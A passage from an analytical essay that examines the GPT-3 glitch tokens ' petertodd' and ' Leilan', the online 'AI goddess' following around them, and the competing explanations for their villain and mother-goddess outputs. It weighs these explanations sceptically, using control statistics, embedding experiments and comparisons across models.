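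There is no reliable count of Leilan's followers. The crypto token would not provide one, because speculators can buy it without believing the story attached to it. *Money Electric*, which HBO broadcast in October 2024, is a documentary about Bitcoin and is separate from any film about Leilan. As ejfox noted, its controversial conclusion was that Peter Todd was Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator.

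"Self-generated" is also misleading. Prideaux wrote that the two characters emerged "unprompted" from the model, but every output about them was a response to a prompt, and Watkins had designed the interviews around a goddess. Most of the outputs came from GPT-3 in the Playground, although the article's opening summary attributes them to ChatGPT.

The reader who mentioned the OVS transmissions had loaded them, the GPT-3 interviews and several of the forum posts into NotebookLM, a Google tool that can turn documents into podcasts. The reader, who is Aymara, compared " Leilan" and " petertodd" to *yanantin*, an Andean concept of opposites that clash but complete each other. This resemblance and the idea of people creating their own gods were part of the attraction. In the comment, the reader brings a religious tradition to the material and extends the story, but does not describe worship.

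According to Religion Watch, Beth Singler of the University of Zurich said that AI spirituality in general might spread because anyone can reuse a prompt and have what feels like a direct experience, without the priests that older religions often relied on as intermediaries. She added that such movements are volatile, because social media and cryptocurrency markets can make them grow overnight. Her first point only partly fits Leilan, because nobody could repeat the original GPT-3 prompts after January 2024, and new followers had to rely on the archive or on other models.

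### Hyperstition and the Leilan Dataset

Watkins calls what was happening "hyperstition", a term from the work of the philosopher Nick Land for a fiction that becomes real because people believe in it and act on it. In 2024 he described the interviews as a "hyperstitional role-playing framework". He later suggested to Prideaux that the collective imagination was turning Leilan into a hyperstition. He answered the objection that she was just a language model by asking, "But what's a real goddess?"

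In this sense, Leilan did become more real after 2023. The interviews presented her emergence as a fact, Claude wrote more texts in her voice, and reports that she had devotees and a crypto token gave new readers a reason to take an interest. But the same could have happened to a character Watkins had invented outright, so her later popularity has no bearing on whether GPT-3 had learned such a character.

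Training data offers a more direct route from fiction to fact. In 2026 Watkins released the Leilan Dataset, a public-domain collection of the interviews and the Claude texts, and listed the training of language models among its intended uses. Version 1.0.2 contains 1,638 records:

| Type of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 interview transcripts | 600 | 37% |
| Responses from Claude models | 1,038 | 63% |
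| Total | 1,638 | 100% |

Each GPT-3 record is a whole interview, while each Claude record is a single response, so the shares do not show how much text each family of models contributed. The Claude records contain 1,181 question-and-answer pairs. Each record is labeled with the model that produced it, so researchers can study the GPT-3 material separately. The release leaves out texts from the GPT-4 base model.

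The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed 108 downloads in one month of 2026. This doesn't measure the number of followers, because one person or automated program can download the files repeatedly, and copies are available elsewhere.

A model trained on these records could write as Leilan without having a glitch token. Watkins first considered such training in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, where he was unsure whether it would draw on a character the model had already learned from other text or simply add "another mask to the stack".

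## Did the model learn these characters, or did readers supply them?

Nobody has shown that GPT-3 learned a Leilan character. Unless some model did, training on the Leilan Dataset could not draw on a character the model already knew. Under-training explains why GPT-3 could not repeat " petertodd" or " Leilan", and *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on detecting glitch tokens, lists repetitive, nonsensical and unrelated outputs among their usual effects. Neither fact explains why the text was so often about tyrants for " petertodd" and a goddess for " Leilan". In *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, the literary scholar Shoemaker (2025) described many glitch tokens as leftover junk from the internet, but added that the reasons for GPT-3's particular responses remained unclear.

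Watkins and his readers proposed four main explanations, and more than one could be partly right:

| Explanation | Who proposed it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The output is nearly random and readers find meaning in it | A commenter on Watkins's April 2023 post | Other strings in the same prompts give similar results |
| A few training texts set the tone | Watkins and several commenters | The themes match what people wrote around each string |
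| The embedding lies between words, near a contrast such as "antagonist" minus "protagonist" | Another commenter | An artificial embedding at the same point produces the same themes |
| The embeddings point towards archetypes that GPT-3 had learned | Watkins, in January 2024 | Other large models have learned the same archetypes |

### Random text and willing readers

The sceptical commenter's null hypothesis was that GPT-3 was producing "basically random garbage" because it had not been trained on " petertodd". The commenter compared the outputs to tarot cards, in which a willing reader can always find a story. The risk is pareidolia, or seeing a meaningful pattern, such as a face, where there is none. Watkins acknowledged this, writing that it "remains to be decided" how far he had succumbed to it.

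An exchange between two other readers shows how this can happen. The first claimed to know exactly who " petertodd" was, and expected anyone who had done a lot of "internal healing work" to recognise "the silent oppressor". The second had done such work but recognised nothing so specific. The first then suggested thinking of an "inner critic", and the second found a vague similarity to a kind of self-loathing. By then the description was loose enough to fit many people's experience.

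Watkins sometimes drew large conclusions from very little text. Asked to repeat " petertodd" at temperature 0, text-davinci-003 answered "Kerrigan", and a slight change of wording produced "Kurzweil". Ray Kurzweil is a futurist who writes about superhuman AI. Watkins had to look up Kerrigan, a character in the video game StarCraft, and then suggested that the model linked the token with ascending to godhood. Both names also begin with K, and two completions are too few to tell which resemblance matters, if either does.

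However, the outputs were not simply random. In the question about steering human civilisation, AI came up in almost 60% of completions for " petertodd" and about 4% for each control string. If each figure comes from 250 completions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 250 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 250) ≈ 0.033

The difference is 0.56, or about 17 standard errors. Researchers often treat two standard errors as enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Even with only 50 completions per prompt, the difference would be more than seven standard errors.

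Chance therefore cannot explain this gap, but the calculation does not identify its cause. The result would be the same if a few texts about software had influenced the token, or if its embedding happened to lie near words about machines.

The second possibility is compatible with a weaker form of the sceptical view. Another commenter thought that glitch tokens had ended up at positions in the model's concept space that were "basically random and therefore extreme". Embeddings stay fixed after training, so even an accidental position could push a model towards the same themes every time.

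Watkins's experiments with GPT-J make this plausible. He gave the model embeddings that belonged to no token and asked it to define them. At temperature 0, every point within 0.5 of the centroid produced the same definition, "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1, where most real tokens lie, the definitions also mentioned power, authority and states of being. GPT-J was not trained on these embeddings, yet its answers had recurring themes, and one of them, power, is also prominent in GPT-3's stories about " petertodd". Some readers suspected that asking for a definition had caused the pattern. Watkins reported that few other prompts reliably produced definitions, but the definitions from those few were almost the same.

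### What GPT-3 may have read

If a token appears only a few times in training, each passage can strongly influence it. Maxwell had described the abuse that he and Todd received on Reddit, and Watkins wondered whether most occurrences of " petertodd" in GPT-3's training data came from such material. He later pointed to the hostility Todd had attracted over changes to Bitcoin's rules. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* notes that many completions about the token mention online controversies, which fits this explanation.

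But the same explanation implies that " gmaxwell" should also have produced dark stories, and Watkins found its behaviour much less remarkable. Perhaps more of the surviving abuse concerned Todd. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Maxwell's theory that the tokens were under-trained because someone removed the abuse before training. If all of the abuse was removed, it could not have made the stories dark. Both explanations can hold only if enough abuse remained to influence the token, but too little for the model to learn to use the token normally. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training text, so outsiders cannot check.

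The case is somewhat better for " Leilan". In the two known pieces of fan fiction, she fights Satan alongside Metatron, Tsukuyomi and Pandora, who are also characters in Puzzle & Dragons. Watkins found that the closest embedding to " Leilan" in GPT-J was " Metatron", after excluding glitch tokens that were close to everything. This suggests that GPT-J had learned something from text about the game or its fan fiction.

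Those sources would lead one to expect a warrior, however, and GPT-3 described a mother more often. Text about the archaeological site Tell Leilan could explain the references to Mesopotamia, but these were common in only one of the three models. GPT-3 may have learned only that " Leilan" was a female name with some connection to gods, and filled in the rest from what it had learned about other goddesses. text-davinci-003 also tended to choose traits based on how a name sounded, which would have helped it do this. When Watkins asked it for poems about made-up names, it typically praised courage if the name sounded male, beauty if female, and mystery if neither.

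Another commenter pointed out that " petertodd" often appears near cryptographic hashes, long strings of characters that look random. The text after the username would then be almost impossible to predict, which might explain why the token made the model behave erratically. The glitch token "SmartyHeaderCode" also often comes before hashes.

Watkins's observation that many " petertodd" outputs mention entropy does not support this idea, because GPT-3's stories used the word to mean decay and destruction, not unpredictability, as in information theory. Unpredictable characters around a username would not teach a model to write about decay. If the idea were right, "SmartyHeaderCode" should also behave similarly, but the prompt that produced the "madness" sentence gave Watkins nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token.

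### A point between words

Some embeddings allow a kind of arithmetic with meanings. In a well-known example, subtracting "man" from the embedding of "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" is a direction that makes other words more feminine.

A commenter suggested that " petertodd" might have landed near a difference of this kind, and offered a rough formula:

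" petertodd" ≈ (antagonist − protagonist) + 0.2 × (technology − person) + 0.2 × (words beginning with N)

The weights were only illustrative. Subtracting one word from another cancels what they share, such as being English nouns, so the result tends to lie closer to the centre of the embedding space. The commenter expected under-trained tokens to lie near the centre too, because training had moved them less. The formula would account for the villains, the references to AI and the many words beginning with N. It might also explain why GPT-3 could not repeat the token, since no ordinary word lies at the point the formula gives.

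The commenter asked davinci-instruct-beta to translate the token. The Czech answer meant "enemy" and the French one "Holocaust denier", but the Chinese answer was "Feynman", the name of a physicist. After seeing examples of word arithmetic, the model described " petertodd" as "dictator" minus "president", "antagonist" minus "protagonist", and "reference" minus "word". The commenter said these experiments did not prove anything. They had the model write about the token rather than measuring its embedding, and they included no results for other glitch tokens.

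A better test would be to calculate the proposed embedding and put it into a model in place of the one for " petertodd". GPT-3's users could send only text, so the commenter suggested using GPT-J or LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Watkins replied that GPT-J did not seem to share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd", and that the token's neighbours in GPT-J were "all pretty innocuous". This is evidence against the formula for GPT-J, but the formula remains untested on GPT-3.

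The same commenter considered whether an unused token might activate a model's representation of itself. This would also explain the references to AI, but the commenter doubted that GPT-3 had such a representation. The control results for " gmaxwell", another glitch token, add to the doubt.

All explanations based on position depend on distances between embeddings being a reliable measure of similarity in meaning. Shoemaker drew attention to commenters who questioned whether they are. If they are not, some of the apparent closeness between tokens could come from the way researchers measured it.

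### Directions for a trickster and a mother

In January 2024, Watkins proposed what he called an "admittedly vague hypothesis" that GPT-3 had inferred two archetypes from the stories in its training text. One combined the Trickster with the Shadow, Carl Jung's term for the parts of the self that a person refuses to acknowledge. The other was the Great Mother. Each archetype would correspond to a direction in the embedding space, and " petertodd" and " Leilan" would by chance point roughly in those directions.

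Watkins compared the tokens to steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add inside a model to shift its output. Alex Turner and colleagues had made one for GPT-2 XL from a single word. Adding the vector for "wedding" while the model was writing about something else turned the text towards weddings. Watkins saw a similar effect in the duck stories. But an ordinary word such as "Satan" would probably darken such a story too, so an effect on tone does not show that a token represents an archetype.

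Watkins had firmer evidence that directions in GPT-J's embedding space carry information. He and Joseph Bloom trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a direction to separate one group of embeddings from the rest. The probes identified a token's first letter with over 97% accuracy. Moving the embedding of " broccoli" away from the direction for B could make GPT-J give the wrong first letter for the word, which suggests the model may use these directions.

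Watkins then had ChatGPT match tokens to the 22 main cards of the Tarot, and easily trained probes that reproduced the matches. This helped convince him that GPT models have directions for archetypes, but he suspected that characters from Shakespeare or The Simpsons would have worked almost as well. If so, the probes show that embeddings encode many kinds of association, but they don't show that archetypes are special. The probes also did not show where " petertodd" and " Leilan" were in GPT-3, because Watkins did not have its embeddings.

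One reader went further and predicted that every language model would have its own equivalent of " petertodd", attached to a different string, because the concept behind it was so important in human language. The few reports from later models do not support this. GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as similar strings of letters. Another reader found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treated " ForCanBeConverted" as an ordinary word, such as "impossible" or "innovate" depending on the context, and wrote formulaic stories around it. This second reader suspected that training for politeness had made the models less inventive, so the result is only weak evidence against the prediction.

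### How the prompts shaped the evidence

Many of Watkins's prompts assumed part of what he wanted to learn. "Leilan is the archetype of" leads the model to name an archetype, and a request for a tale about two characters encourages it to contrast them. The character-matching prompt required a name, even if the model associated " petertodd" with nobody in particular. Watkins also tended to follow up and quote the most striking outputs, so the published examples make the characters seem more consistent than they were.

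The association with AI does not clearly separate the two tokens either, since text-davinci-003 also made it for " Leilan".

Watkins has a reasonable reply to the charge of selective quotation. He archived 400 poems unedited, and most of them were bleak even though the prompt mentioned no archetype or villain. It is hard to attribute that bleakness to readers alone, but the post does not compare these poems with poems about other glitch tokens.

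He also reported results at temperature 0, where a researcher cannot pick a favourite from many random samples but can still choose among prompts. These results were inconsistent, with " petertodd" appearing as an anti-hero in some cases and a hero in others.

The most important missing comparison is between the lists of villains produced with " petertodd" and those produced with control strings. According to *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, the linked data files include controls made with randomly selected tokens "where appropriate", but the post gives no villain counts from them. If a control string produced Satan, under any name, in at most 30% of 250 answers, the difference from the 40% for " petertodd" would exceed two standard errors. But randomly selected tokens are mostly ordinary words and word fragments, so a fair test would also need other glitch tokens.

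### The same tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Watkins later tested both tokens in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which share GPT-3's vocabulary. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* describes three prompts. One began "The archetypes " Leilan" and " petertodd" represent, respectively", and the other two each asked about one archetype. Watkins ran each prompt 250 times per model at temperature 1, producing 2,250 completions. He then asked three chatbots, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, to identify the themes in the completions.

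Claude Opus summarised them as follows:

| Model | " petertodd" | " Leilan" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | A male ruler or priest, linked with the sun and fire | A mother, helper or healer, linked with the moon and water |
| GPT-2 XL | An ordinary, conservative man, sometimes a villain | A mother goddess and source of life |
| GPT-J | A warrior, king or scholar, sometimes aggressive | A priestess, goddess or queen mother |

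The most consistent result is that all three models portrayed " Leilan" as female. Each model's training began with its own random embeddings, so an accidental embedding position would be unlikely to produce a similar figure in all three. Shared training text, or something the models had learned about the name, is a more likely cause. The " petertodd" character was milder than in GPT-3 and varied more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 often linked it with technical skill, which would suit a software developer.

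The summaries are much weaker evidence than counts would be. They omit how many completions contained each theme, and the study describes no control names. The prompts also described the tokens as archetypes. All three chatbots came out after Watkins's first posts about the characters, so their training data may have included what he expected to find.

The chatbots also disagreed about the same data. Claude Opus found that " petertodd" represented authority and " Leilan" support in GPT-2 small's completions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 associated " Leilan" with kings and established power, and " petertodd" with people who challenged the established order. GPT-4o wrote that its data mainly concerned " Leilan", then suggested what " petertodd" might represent if it were her opposite, so the contrast in its summary came at least partly from GPT-4o itself.

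Claude Sonnet 3.5 addressed the concern about paired prompts, finding that in GPT-J the basic characteristics tended to persist when the prompt mentioned only one token. But it also found a lot of inconsistency and concluded that the model had no completely stable conception of either character.

An appendix on possible links with Iain McGilchrist's work shows how easily chatbots can extend such a pattern. McGilchrist argues that the two halves of the brain attend to the world in different ways, and all three chatbots matched " petertodd" to the left hemisphere and " Leilan" to the right. Almost any pair of opposites can be matched to another pair like this.

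Watkins also asked each model 150 times for a list of twenty words associated with each token, and presented the results as word clouds. The lists for " petertodd" contained many more negative words than the archetype completions, along with some that clearly related to the Bitcoin developer. Watkins did not know why the two kinds of prompt gave different results.

Readers had already found the Bitcoin connection in GPT-2. Besides the imitation developer chats, the automatic search for prompts produced a continuation that resembled an email about Bitcoin dated March 2016. Another reader trained GPT-2 XL on additional text and reported early signs that its completions about " petertodd" had shifted from "the bitcoin guy" towards the strange behaviour seen in GPT-3. If that result holds, it shows that training can teach a model the character, but not that GPT-2 XL already had it.

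### Why asking a newer model cannot settle the question

A newer model may describe " petertodd" as a trickster and " Leilan" as a goddess because its training data included text about them. Watkins's posts and the Leilan Dataset are public, as are later accounts in Ecstatic Integration and Religion Watch, which reported claims about "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" inside language models. If a newer model failed to describe them, that would not count against Watkins's hypothesis either, because its vocabulary would not contain the original tokens needed to activate the supposed directions.

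Chatbots can write as gods even without a glitch token. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) analysed two conversations that Shanahan had with Claude 3 Opus, one of 43,000 words and the other of 14,000. In the shorter one, he asked the model to play an "Incarnate Goddess", named the mythology writers Robert Graves and James Frazer as sources, and listed the roles "mother, seducer, creatrix". Claude replied as an ecstatic goddess, with many words in capitals. Isis, Inanna and Demeter also came up in the conversations.

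The prompts strongly influenced what Claude wrote. Shanahan asked it to become Maitreya, the future Buddha, and it repeatedly called itself "Claude-Maitreya" afterwards. When he suggested a cup of tea, it described itself sipping tea. Long, mythic interviews with " Leilan" are therefore poor evidence for a learned character, since a suitable prompt made of ordinary words can produce similar text. Such prompting does not explain GPT-3's results in short control tests, where only the name changed.

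Shanahan and Singler also describe a loop in which people publish fiction by or about AI, developers include it in training data, and the next models become more likely to play similar characters. Some people hope to use this loop to encourage benevolent AI. Because of the loop, a later model's familiarity with " Leilan" could come from the publicity about GPT-3.

GPT-2 and GPT-J avoid this problem because their training ended before anyone wrote about the two characters. Researchers can also inspect and change their embeddings. They could compare " petertodd" and " Leilan" with many other under-trained tokens and with random embeddings, using the same neutral prompts, and have people classify the completions without knowing which token produced them. One commenter proposed a related experiment with Llama 2, making glitch tokens by adding entries to its vocabulary and leaving them untrained.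 If those tokens produced villains and goddesses just as often, GPT-3's characters would need no special explanation. If they did not, researchers could next examine the texts in which the two strings appeared.
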